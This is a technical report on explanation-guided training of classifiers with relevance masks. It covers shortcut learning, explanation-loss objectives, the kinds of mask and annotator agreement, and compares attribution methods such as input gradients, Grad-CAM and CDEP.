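# Training neural networks with ground-truth relevance masks: what it requires and where the masks cannot be had

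## What saliency training with relevance masks is

Saliency training with relevance masks trains a neural network on both the right answer for each example and a relevance mask, which marks the parts of the input that matter to that answer. During training, a program computes a saliency map, which scores every part of the input by its influence on the network's output, and adds a penalty where the map disagrees with the mask. Researchers use the technique mainly on images and text, where a person can outline the object or underline the phrase that determines the answer. The usual purpose is to stop a network from reaching right answers by relying on irrelevant details. *Going Beyond XAI*, a survey by Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), groups it with related methods under the term explanation-guided learning. Other names include explanation supervision, attention supervision and learning from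 explanation.

### Classifiers and saliency maps

A neural network takes a list of numbers, its input features, and computes an output from them. For a photograph, the features are the brightness values of the pixels; for a tissue sample, they might be the activity levels of several thousand genes. A classifier is a network that outputs a score for each of several classes, such as "benign" and "malignant". The scores depend on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses examples with known labels and a loss function, which measures how far the scores are from those labels. An algorithm calculates how the loss would change with each weight, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because the loss depends only on the scores and the labels, training can settle on any weights that produce the right labels, regardless of which features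 the network relies on.

A saliency map comes from turning the same calculation round: hold the weights fixed, and work out how the output would change with each input feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate this with a linear model, whose score for a class is S(x) = w·x + b. Here the size of each weight in w directly measures how much its pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

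S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x = x₀

The vector w is the input gradient. Its absolute values, arranged in the shape of the image, form the saliency map. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. A high value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. Computing the map requires one backward pass through the network and no masks. The network in their experiments was trained on 1.2 million images with only class labels. Procedures that compute saliency maps are called attribution methods. Input gradients are the simplest, and another common choice is Grad-CAM, which takes gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels.

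### Shortcuts

Skin cancer images show why labels alone may not be enough to train a classifier. The ISIC archive pools photographs of skin lesions from many independent groups. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) reports that one of these groups, which studied moles in children, placed large coloured patches on the skin beside the healthy moles. In the version of the data used in *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), 9,209 of the 19,370 benign images contain such patches. A classifier can therefore get nearly half the benign images right by detecting patches, without using the lesion. On test images without patches, the classifier in that study wrongly flagged half of the benign lesions.

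The patch is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations the model is meant for. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains why ordinary testing misses such features. Developers usually split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so the patches accompany benign moles in both, and a rule based on patches scores as well as a rule based on lesions. The two rules score differently only under distribution shift, when the test data differ systematically from the training data. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove the problem. According to the paper, data alone rarely constrain a model sufficiently, so the model also needs assumptions that the data don't supply.

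A mask is one way to supply that assumption. A positive mask marks the features that matter, here the lesion, and a negative mask marks features known not to matter, here the patch. The 2021 skin cancer study used negative masks on 292 images, 1.5% of its training set, and trained the finished classifier for one more pass through the data. Accuracy then fell on test images with patches and rose on those without, as expected if the classifier had come to rely less on patches. However, the correction applies only to what the masks mark, and a patch mask does not record image scale. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) notes that the benign images with patches also appear at a consistently lower scale, which may make them easier to classify even for a model that ignores the patch.

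### The training objective

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give the classical objective in a form that covers most methods. With slightly simpler symbols it reads:

L = L_pred(f(x), y) + λ · L_exp(s(f, x, y), m)

Here f is the network, x the input, y the right answer, s the saliency map and m the mask. The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The second is the explanation loss, which grows as the saliency map differs more from the mask. The weight λ sets how much the explanation loss counts, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training.

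Suppose a linear model scores a lesion as benign by w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ measures the regularity of the lesion's border and x₂ measures how much of the image a coloured patch fills. The input gradient is (w₁, w₂). If a negative mask marks x₂, and the explanation loss is the squared gradient at marked features, the objective becomes L_pred + λw₂². Training pushes w₂ towards zero, more strongly as λ rises, so the model has to fit the labels mostly through w₁. In a linear model the gradient is the same for every example, so one mask would be enough for the whole dataset. In a deep network the gradient changes from input to input, and a patch may be in the top left corner of one image and at the bottom of the next, so each example normally has its own mask.

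The saliency map must also be differentiable with respect to the network's weights, because training adjusts each weight according to how the explanation loss changes with it. When the map is an input gradient, this means taking a derivative of a derivative, which modern software does automatically.

The two terms can conflict. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) describes their gradients pointing in different directions and leading the model into a poor local optimum, a setting of the weights that small changes cannot improve. Some conflict is unavoidable, since in the skin data the prediction loss favours using the patch and the explanation loss opposes it. The effect of the conflict depends on the form of the explanation loss and on λ. In biomedical images, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) finds that different forms of the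 loss lead to markedly different explanations, and that changing λ improves one aspect of explanation quality while worsening another.

Gao and colleagues add a third term to the objective, for attribution priors. These are general expectations about saliency maps, for example that only a few features should score highly. They require no masks, which makes them important for data where masks are missing.

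### From highlighted phrases to input gradients

The idea of collecting reasons along with labels began in text classification. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko proposed that people who label training documents should also highlight the phrases that support the label. They called these phrases rationales. One of the three researchers marked the words that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film in 1,800 film reviews, averaging about eight and a half rationales per review.

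The classifier was a support vector machine, which separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Each rationale yielded a contrast example, which was the same review with that phrase deleted. If x is a positive review, v is its contrast example and w is the classifier's weight vector, the classifier had to satisfy w·x − w·v ≥ μ, so that deleting the evidence lowered the review's score by at least μ. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Training on the rationales alone did worse than training on whole reviews without any rationales.

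Deletion works for phrases but poorly for pictures. Zaidan and colleagues gave the example of an annotator who highlights the crossing lines that distinguish an 8 from a 0. Turning those pixels white or black creates new shapes instead of just removing the evidence. They sketched an alternative, which Zaidan and Eisner (2008) developed in *Modeling Annotators*. This approach fits the classifier jointly with a probability model of how an annotator chooses rationales. Training maximises the probability of the label multiplied by the probability of the rationale. Taking the negative logarithm turns that product into a sum of two losses, one for the label and one for the rationale, which is the same form as the objective above.

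*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) extended the approach to neural networks, citing the work on annotator rationales as a forerunner. Drucker and Le Cun had shown in 1992 that penalising input gradients everywhere can improve a network's performance on new data. Ross and colleagues applied the penalty only where a negative mask marks a feature as irrelevant, so their method does not need contrast examples. Gao and colleagues credit them with the first framework of this kind that applies to images.

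One of their tests used handwritten digits, on which their network normally reached 96% test accuracy. They added a small grey square to a corner of every image, with a shade that depended on the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. Training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%. When they trained with masks over the squares, test accuracy returned to the level of the unaltered digits. This is strong evidence that the penalty can remove a shortcut, but the conditions were favourable because they had planted the squares themselves and knew exactly what to mask.

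### Plausibility and fidelity

Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should change the behaviour. This argument depends on faithfulness, which is separate from plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. A saliency map is plausible if it agrees with what people mark as relevant, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the features the model uses. Dembinsky and colleagues use "fidelity" interchangeably with faithfulness.

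A map of the uncorrected skin classifier that highlights the coloured patch has high fidelity and low plausibility. It looks wrong because the classifier relies on the wrong feature. A map that highlighted the lesion while the classifier still depended on the patch would have low fidelity and high plausibility, and would be more dangerous because it would reassure a doctor without cause. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that human judgement has no place in measuring fidelity, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. The usual tests are experiments on the model, such as deleting the features with the highest saliency scores and checking whether the output changes.

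Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse. Gao and colleagues define faithfulness as staying true to the model's reasoning, but their medical example is about whether the explanation matches the diagnostic reasoning of human experts, which is plausibility.

An explanation loss directly improves plausibility by reducing disagreement with the mask. It can change which features the model uses only indirectly, and that change may not be proportional to the gain in plausibility. In experiments with planted shortcuts, Dembinsky and colleagues found that losses on the saliency map raised the share of saliency inside the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, while average accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points.

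### Two meanings of "supervised saliency"

The phrase "supervised saliency" also covers a different technique, and this overlap affects what people think the limits of mask training are. *A Scalable Saliency-Based Feature Selection Method with Instance Level Information* (Cancela, Bolón-Canedo and colleagues, 2019) divides saliency methods into semi-supervised and supervised. The semi-supervised methods compute gradients from a classifier trained on labels, as Simonyan and colleagues did. The supervised methods train a network to reproduce a mask the same size as its input. Given a picture of a cat, the network returns the pixels that belong to the cat. This is semantic segmentation, and the examples the paper cites are networks built to detect the salient object in a picture.

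This report is about classifiers trained with an explanation loss. Such a classifier still outputs a label, unlike a segmentation network, which outputs a mask. The classifier needs relevance masks only during training, and its saliency map is derived from the same function that makes the prediction.

Cancela and colleagues write that supervised saliency methods give better results but have two limits. First, someone must know in advance which features are relevant for every training example. This is easy for images, they write, but not always possible for other data, such as data from DNA microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in one sample. Second, they say the methods work only for classification, not for regression (predicting a number). For these reasons, Cancela and colleagues based their own feature-selection method on semi-supervised saliency.

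The first limit also applies to explanation losses, but less severely, because not every example needs a mask. In the scheme of Ross and colleagues, an example with a blank mask adds nothing to the explanation loss, and the skin cancer study used only 292 masks. Even this smaller number is hard to obtain for microarray data. People can trace a cat in a photograph because they know what a cat looks like, but a list of gene activities from one patient has nothing comparable to trace.

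The limit on regression applies to segmentation networks, which classify each pixel and so don't output a single number as the answer. Explanation losses can be used for regression because they require only an output that is differentiable with respect to the input. A predicted number meets that requirement as well as a class score does, so a squared error can replace the classification loss without changing the rest of the objective. Cancela and colleagues compute gradient saliency for regression networks that predict the position of 53,500 CT images along the body and the energies of 16,242 molecules. They could have compared the saliency maps with masks if they had had any. Their paper does not cite Ross and colleagues, and its remark about regression is best read as a statement about segmentation alone. The obstacle to using an explanation loss on microarray data is the lack of masks.

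## What a relevance mask must record to count as ground truth

Whether a dataset can have relevance masks depends on what a mask has to record. Researchers have trained networks on object outlines, rectangles, highlighted words and eye movements, and often call all of these ground truth. Some of these annotations show very little about which features matter to the answer.

### Kinds of mask

A negative mask needs the least knowledge, because the annotator marks only irrelevant features and leaves the rest undecided. Ross and colleagues preferred it because the input gradient for an irrelevant feature should be zero, while nobody can state in advance how large it should be for a relevant one. Even a relevant feature can have a gradient close to zero when the example lies far from the boundary between two classes.

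Positive masks often begin as object outlines or bounding boxes. Both record where an object is, but a box is coarser because it marks every pixel in the rectangle as relevant. *Self-Guided Multiple Instance Learning for Weakly Supervised Disease Classification and Localization* (2020) shows a chest X-ray in which the box around an infiltrate, a cloudy area in the lung, also includes the heart region. A box becomes a relevance mask only when someone selects it for a particular decision. In *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining* (2018), Zhang, Niebles and Soto automated this selection for questions about photographs by choosing boxes whose descriptions share words with the question or its answer. For the same photograph, "How many people are there?" yields boxes around individual people, while "What are the people doing?" yields larger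 regions.

Other masks record what a person did while making a decision. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) showed online workers a blurred photograph with a question and had them sharpen parts of the photograph with the mouse. Workers who did not know the answer sometimes stopped too soon. For example, a worker asked how many players were visible might uncover two, answer "two" and never reach the third. Other workers were shown the answer and told to sharpen as little as possible. When a second group of people saw only the images these workers had sharpened, they answered with 78.7% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for masks made without the answer and 80.0% for the original photographs.

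Eye tracking records where someone looked, including places they searched without finding anything. *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recorded radiologists' gaze from the moment each chest X-ray appeared, while they studied it and dictated a report. Timestamps on the dictated words help match gaze to findings, but a radiologist may look at a healthy area to rule it out.

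These differences affect training. In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) trained one type of network to tell real irises from fake or abnormal ones, such as printouts and glass eyes, and tested it on fake and abnormal types absent from training. With labels alone, the network missed an average of 77.8% of these at a setting that rejected 1% of real eyes. Adding iris outlines raised the miss rate by 1.2 percentage points, and adding hand-drawn marks raised it by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Adding eye-tracking masks lowered it by 8.2 to 10.6 points. The hand-drawn marks and eye-tracking data came from separate studies, so the kind of mask may not explain the whole difference.

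*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, defines a rationale as enough text to support the label, but not necessarily all the text that supports it. In a film review, for example, an annotator may leave some supporting sentences unmarked because the marked ones are enough. An explanation loss that treats every unmarked word as irrelevant would then penalise the model for using good evidence.

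Annotation rules can cause the same problem. e-SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. According to *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025), the instructions led annotators to leave words that appear in both sentences unmarked, although shared words are obvious evidence that one sentence follows from the other. Training on these masks lowered classification performance, while training on masks for hate speech and restaurant reviews did not.

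Synthetic data, such as the digits with planted squares, have masks known by construction, but more than one mask may be correct. Ross and colleagues made two classes of five-by-five-pixel images. In one class, the four corner pixels shared a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours; in the other, neither rule held. Either rule alone separates the classes perfectly. The network consistently learned the corner rule, but switched to the top-row rule when negative masks covered the corners.

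### Three senses of ground truth

A mask can correctly mark the features that cause the label, the features a person uses to assign it, or the features that are enough for a model to predict it. In a photograph of a cat on a sofa, the animal causes the label "cat", so a mask of the causal features covers the whole cat. A person recognises the cat mainly from its face and ears. A patch of fur might be enough for a model, or the sofa alone if most cats in its training data lie on sofas.

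The outline therefore includes many pixels that add no evidence and leaves out the sofa, which does add evidence. Whether a mask should count the sofa as relevant depends on whether cats will still lie on sofas where the model is meant to work, which the photograph can't show. The causal sense of relevance is the one that matters for removing shortcuts, but most collection methods record what a person used or where an object was.

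Even a mask that is right in all three senses does not record how a feature matters. Ross and colleagues describe a model that predicted hospital readmission for pneumonia patients and treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, because patients with asthma had received better care. Asthma does affect the risk, a doctor would consider it, and it helped the model predict readmission. A positive mask would therefore mark asthma as relevant, and the model would satisfy the mask even though it had the direction of the effect wrong.

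### Conditions for a usable mask

For a mask to serve as ground truth, four conditions have to hold:

- Each feature means something by itself.
- A person can judge relevance before training begins.
- Relevance lies in particular features, not in the input as a whole or in something missing from it.
- Each example has one right mask.

Photographs and X-rays meet the condition of meaningful features only at the level of regions, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. People recognise a face or a shadow on the lung, and the mask gives each pixel the relevance of its region. Such a mask can show which area suffices, but not which pixels are necessary. Das and colleagues point out that people would probably still answer correctly if someone blacked out random pixels, so they call a necessary mask in pixels ill-posed. Sentences are better suited to masks because words have meanings of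 their own, but words also work in combination. *LiTEx* (2025) reports that annotators can highlight the same words for the same label and still explain their choice differently.

Almost anyone can judge in advance which parts of a cat photograph are relevant, and a fluent reader can do the same for most sentences. A chest X-ray requires a radiologist, and even then the mask may inherit an error in the label. ChestX-ray14 contains 112,120 X-rays whose labels a program extracted from written reports. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) notes that a single radiologist drew each of the dataset's 984 boxes after seeing the name of the extracted finding. Such a box records where the finding would be, but does not independently confirm that it is there. *Learning Hierarchical Attention for Weakly-supervised Chest X-Ray Abnormality Localization and Diagnosis*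 (2021) also found that some boxes were missing in pneumonia cases when a senior radiologist drew new ones.

Relevance has a clear location when the label names something present, such as a cat, an infiltrate or an insult, but absence is harder to mark. The answer "two players" depends on there being no third player anywhere in the photograph. A normal X-ray has no abnormal area to outline, and 22.8% of the X-rays in the main phase of REFLACX were normal. The evidence for an enlarged heart is its size relative to the chest, which is a relation between regions.

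Masks for text must also record whether an annotator found nothing to highlight or nobody annotated the text, because an explanation loss has to treat the two cases differently. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) examines Wikipedia comments in which annotators had highlighted personal attacks. The highlights covered an average of 35% of the words in attacking comments and less than 5% in the others. For a comment with no attack, an empty mask is the correct annotation.

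### Agreement between annotators

If each example has one right mask, competent people should mark the same features. Measured agreement varies widely:

| What people marked | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for or against factual claims | Cohen's kappa | 0.85 |
| Sentence pairs in e-SNLI | Cohen's kappa | 0.74 |
| Film reviews | Cohen's kappa | 0.71 |
| Passages answering yes/no questions | Cohen's kappa | 0.62 |
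| Hate speech | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.46 |
| Photographs sharpened with a mouse | Rank correlation | 0.62 |
| X-rays: enlarged heart | Overlap | 0.75 |
| X-rays: consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) | Overlap | 0.36–0.37 |
| X-rays: atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | Overlap | 0.29–0.37 |

Kappa and alpha are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Overlap is the area two marks share divided by the total area they cover. These measures are not comparable, so the table can't be used to rank photographs against sentences.

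The kappa values come from DeYoung and colleagues. Those for film reviews, yes/no questions and sentence pairs overstate agreement, because they compare each annotator with a majority vote that included the same annotator. The value for factual claims is based on 24 documents. *Learning to Explain* (2026) quotes the figure for hate speech and adds its own alphas of 0.84 for sentiment and 0.64 for grammar. Those two are hard to compare with the rest, because people were checking marks that a language model had already made, which makes agreement more likely.

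The X-ray figures are from Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues, who had five radiologists draw ellipses on the same images in two rounds. Between rounds, the radiologists discussed their worst disagreements and received written instructions. The overlap between their ellipses rose from 0.29 to 0.37 for atelectasis and barely changed for consolidation. The radiologists also often disagreed about whether atelectasis was present.

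High agreement can be less informative than it looks when the relevant region is usually in the same place. Hearts are in much the same place in every X-ray, and Qiu found that one fixed box passed a loose test of locating an enlarged heart in all of them. The effect is milder in the photographs. Das and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between different people's masks, while a single blob at the centre of every image has a correlation of 0.46 with those masks.

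Experts given identical instructions can also differ systematically. Qiu compared two groups of radiologists who had outlined the same findings in 1,294 cases. One group's masks had a median area 68% of the other's. An explanation loss would therefore push a network towards tighter or looser saliency maps depending on who drew the masks.

People may choose the same label for different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted annotators' written explanations of sentence pairs into eight types of reasoning. When four annotators all chose the same label, agreement on the type of reasoning averaged 0.76 in one dataset and 0.62 in another. In the second dataset it was still 0.54 when the labels split three ways, so agreement on the label was a poor guide to agreement on the reason. The same reason can also lead to different labels. In an example from *In the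 Eye of the Beholder* (2026), an annotator judged whether a scene was in Colorado, once from text and once from a picture. The annotator chose "neutral" one time and "contradiction" the other, both times because nothing established the location.

### Whether rationales are sufficient and necessary

Agreement shows that people mark the same words, but not that those words determine the label. Carton and colleagues tested this on six text datasets by comparing a model's output on the full text x, on the rationale r alone, and on the text with the rationale removed, x∖r. If p is the probability of the class that the model predicts from the full text, then:

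sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(r))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x∖r))

A rationale that is both sufficient and necessary scores close to 1 on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Human rationales often scored lower. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four models tested, their comprehensiveness was only 0.3 to 0.5, and their sufficiency was lower than with simpler models on five of the six datasets.

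A low score may come from a bad mask or a bad model. One annotator marked the evidence for an album's release date but not the album's title, so sufficiency was 0.005. Another marked one personal attack but missed a second in the same comment, so removing the marked words changed almost nothing. Other low scores came from the model. One example paired a sentence in which a man sits with one in which he is lying down. The annotator marked exactly those two verbs, but RoBERTa had not learned that they conflict, so sufficiency was 0.002.

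Human rationales look better when judged by accuracy. On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa classified rationales alone more accurately than full texts, either without retraining or after training on rationales. The exceptions were the sentiment and personal-attack datasets. Human rationales can therefore contain enough information for a correct answer even when removing the context makes a model less confident.

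In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) asked whether sufficiency predicts which rationales will help in training. They used the plain difference p(x) − p(r) for the correct label, so a low value means a sufficient rationale. They expected correct predictions to have low values, but across six datasets and four models they mostly found the opposite at the extremes. They concluded that the score measures the influence of the surrounding context more than the quality of the rationale. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because a model that misclassifies the full text already gives the correct label a low probability, which has little room to fall.

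They also compared two ways of combining several annotators' marks on hate speech. One mask contained every word that any annotator highlighted, and the other contained only the words they all highlighted. The broader mask was more sufficient for all four models, and training on it usually helped more. At least for hate speech, the words annotators disagreed about carried useful evidence, and a mask from one strict annotator would have left many of them out.

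## How a mask enters the loss function

The attribution method and the formula for the explanation loss both affect what a network learns from a mask. If the attribution map misses a feature that the network relies on, no formula can penalise that feature. Two formulas can also differ on which of two maps is closer to the same mask.

### Taking the derivative of a saliency map

Let F be the network's output, θ one of its weights, and d a feature that a negative mask marks as irrelevant. The simplest penalty is the squared input gradient, (∂F/∂x_d)². To adjust θ, the training algorithm needs the derivative of this penalty with respect to θ:

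2 · (∂F/∂x_d) · (∂²F/∂θ∂x_d)

The last factor is the rate at which the network's sensitivity to feature d changes with the weight. Computing it takes two backward passes. The first runs from the output to the input and produces the saliency map, and the second runs back through that whole calculation to the weights. Drucker and Le Cun called this double backpropagation. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) reports that they derived the formulas only for networks with one hidden layer. Software can now compute the derivatives automatically for much deeper networks.

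Many image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For a single unit with F = v · max(0, wx), the input gradient is vw when wx is positive and 0 when wx is negative. The penalty (vw)² pushes v and w towards zero while wx is positive, but drops abruptly to 0 when wx becomes negative. A network with thousands of units has many such jumps in its loss. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* describes them in detail and argues that they are not a big problem in practice.

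The extra pass takes more time and memory. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) explain in *Interpretations are Useful* that the software has to store gradients as well as activations for every layer, which they say more than doubles the memory needed. When they trained a small digit classifier with Ross and colleagues' penalty, memory use rose by only 70%, and each pass through the training data took 11.2 seconds instead of 4.7. On a large network, memory limits the batch size, which is the number of examples the algorithm processes before each adjustment of the weights.

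Some attribution methods can't be used as training signals. LIME, for example, removes random parts of an input and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, left LIME out of their comparison because it isn't differentiable.

### Confident predictions and saturated features

Input gradients can be close to zero even for features that matter a lot. Suppose a two-class network computes a score z = w·x and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gradient of p with respect to x is p(1 − p)w. This is 0.25w when the two classes are equally likely (p = 0.5), but only about 0.01w at p = 0.99. If a coloured patch pushes the skin classifier's probability that a lesion is benign close to 1, the gradient at the patch will be tiny, and penalising it will have little effect.

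Ross and colleagues largely avoid this by penalising the gradient of the sum of the log probabilities over all classes. With two classes that gradient is (1 − 2p)w, which is −0.98w at p = 0.99 and zero at p = 0.5, so the penalty acts mainly on confident predictions. They report that log probabilities worked best in practice, and that summing over all classes gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class.

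Taking logarithms doesn't help when the score no longer changes with the input. If the score is min(x, 1) and x = 2, a small change to x has no effect, so the gradient is zero, even though the whole score of 1 came from x. A negative mask over x would therefore produce no penalty.

Integrated gradients solve this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

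saliency of feature d = (x_d − x′_d) · average of ∂F/∂x_d along the line

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, the full score. Computing the average takes several gradient computations per example, and training has to differentiate through all of them. Rao and colleagues avoided this extra computation by using X-DNNs, which are ReLU networks without additive constants. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the gradient is constant along a line from zero and one backward pass gives the exact result.

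Multiplying the ordinary gradient by the input takes less computation. In a ReLU network, the product is each feature's contribution to the linear function that the network computes near that input. However, the product is zero for the saturated feature above and for any feature whose value is zero, such as a black pixel, so a penalty on the product cannot stop a network from responding to that pixel.

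Gradient times input is also noisy in deep networks. Researchers have compared it as a training signal with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. The simplest version of this method is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks, but adding a small stabilising constant gives cleaner maps. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that training on the cleaner maps produced more accurate classifiers that relied less on image backgrounds, especially with deep networks and large images.

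### Coarser maps and other ways to divide up the score

Grad-CAM starts from the feature maps of a late layer, each of which is a coarse grid showing where in the image one of the network's learned patterns occurs. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, give the calculation for a class score y and feature maps Fᵏ, each with H × W cells:

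aₖ = (1/HW) · Σ ∂y/∂Fᵏ, summed over the cells of Fᵏ

saliency map = max(0, Σₖ aₖFᵏ)

ResNet-50, a common image classifier, reduces an image of 224 × 224 pixels to final feature maps of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell of the saliency map therefore covers 32 × 32 pixels, and the map has to be enlarged before it can be compared with a full-size mask. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, found that this enlargement prevented a precise reading of the maps. Replacing negative values with zero also loses information, because a coloured patch that counts as evidence against "malignant" then leaves no mark on the map for that class.

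In return, Grad-CAM needs gradients only for the layers after the feature maps. *CYBORG* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2021) reduced the computation further by using class activation mapping, an older method that needs only a forward pass. It multiplies each final feature map by the network's weight connecting that map to the class. In a network like ResNet-50, which averages each final feature map and then applies one linear layer, the Grad-CAM value aₖ is that same weight divided by HW, so the two methods differ only in scale and in how they treat negative values.

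Contextual decomposition splits the network's calculation at each layer into a part β that comes from a chosen group of features, such as the pixels of a patch, and a remainder γ. The two always add up to the full value, and at the last layer β is the group's contribution to the class score. Rieger and colleagues built a training method, CDEP, on this split. It converts the contributions to probabilities, then adds up the absolute differences between β and a target, which is zero for an irrelevant patch. Because the split happens during the forward pass, training needs no second derivative.

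In the CDEP paper's small digit test, CDEP was slower than Ross and colleagues' penalty, taking 17.1 seconds for each pass through the data, and used about 50% more memory. CDEP has the advantage when developers start from an existing network, freeze its early layers and train only the last few. It doesn't need gradients for the frozen layers, whereas Ross and colleagues' penalty uses input gradients, which still have to pass through them.

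CDEP can also penalise the contributions of single pixels without penalising those of combinations of pixels. Rieger and colleagues tested this on digits whose colour identified them in the training set but was misleading in the test set. A mask of a region can't separate colour from shape in these images because the same pixels carry both, but a single pixel on its own carries only colour. Penalising single pixels raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, while Ross and colleagues' penalty left it at 0.2%. Guessing would give 10%, and CDEP removed only part of the reliance on colour.

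B-cos networks are a different kind of classifier. Their output for class k is a weighted sum of the input, W_k(x)·x, where the weights W_k(x) depend on the input. Multiplying each weight by its input value gives a pixel-resolution map whose values sum exactly to the output. To train on these maps, Rao and colleagues had to write a new version of the software, because the original treated the weights as constants when computing derivatives.

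| Attribution method | Extra work in training | Detail | Confident or saturated predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Second derivative through the whole network | Single features | Can vanish; log probabilities help when the network is confident |
| Gradient times input | Same as input gradient | Single features, but noisy | Vanishes where the score is flat or the input is zero |
| Integrated gradients | Several gradients per example, or one in an X-DNN | Single features | Still credits saturated features |
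| Grad-CAM | Gradients through the last layers only | Coarse grid | No effect if one linear layer follows the feature maps |
| Contextual decomposition | Longer forward pass | Any chosen group of features | Divides up the score itself |
| B-cos | Second derivative through a special network | Single pixels | Divides up the score itself |

Rao and colleagues compared several of these methods on photographs of everyday objects, using bounding boxes as masks. After training with saliency computed at the pixels, 71.7% of positive saliency fell inside the boxes for B-cos networks, compared with 62.3% for X-DNNs and 55.8% for ordinary networks. The B-cos networks were also the most accurate of the three, and their maps had matched the boxes best even before training on masks. Applying the loss at the last layer improved all three kinds of network. In a B-cos network, applying it at a middle layer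 improved the pixel-level maps about as much as applying it at the pixels did, and training was 1.7 times as fast.

These figures measure plausibility. Friedrich and colleagues tested whether a correction made through one attribution method also appears in another. They trained on digits with planted squares and measured how much of each square a saliency map highlighted:

| Trained with a penalty on | Square highlighted by input gradients | Square highlighted by Grad-CAM |
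|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.1% | 38.7% |
| Input gradients | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 11.9% | 1.5% |

The improvement carried over only partly, so a clean map from the method used in training is weak evidence that the network ignores the shortcut. The choice of method also affected accuracy. On pictures of clothing with the same kind of squares, Friedrich and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 58.3% without a penalty. Penalties on input gradients raised it to 89.4%, the same as on pictures without squares, while penalties on Grad-CAM and contextual decomposition raised it to 78.6% and 76.7%. Input gradients may have had an advantage because the squares were only four pixels wide.

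In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) replaced input gradients with influence functions, which account for how the trained model would change if the training data changed. They report that this corrects a classifier considerably faster. Friedrich and colleagues reached 87.6% with influence functions on the clothing pictures, but found them slow, demanding and hard to train with. They had to cap the loss to keep the gradients from growing out of control.

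### Penalties outside the mask

A loss can penalise saliency in irrelevant places and leave the network free to choose among the rest, as the penalty of Ross and colleagues does. Let N_d be 1 where a negative mask marks feature d and 0 elsewhere, and let ŷ_k be the predicted probability of class k. For one example, their explanation loss is:

L_exp = Σ_d N_d · (∂/∂x_d Σ_k log ŷ_k)²

They penalized the use of marked features instead of deleting them because annotations can be imprecise. The network can still use a feature that someone marked by mistake if doing so lowers the prediction loss by more than it raises the penalty.

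For medical scans, Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, turned the outline of a lesion into a mask of everything outside it. With M_d equal to 1 inside the lesion and ŷ₁ the output for "unhealthy", the loss is the length of the gradient vector outside the lesion:

L_exp = ‖(1 − M) · ∂ŷ₁/∂x‖

This length is not squared, so the penalty pushes small gradients toward zero as strongly as large ones. A squared penalty would weaken as the gradient approached zero. A second version replaces ŷ₁ with |ŷ₁ − ŷ₀|, the difference between the outputs for "unhealthy" and "healthy". A pixel that raises both outputs equally then adds nothing to the loss, because it doesn't help to distinguish the two classes.

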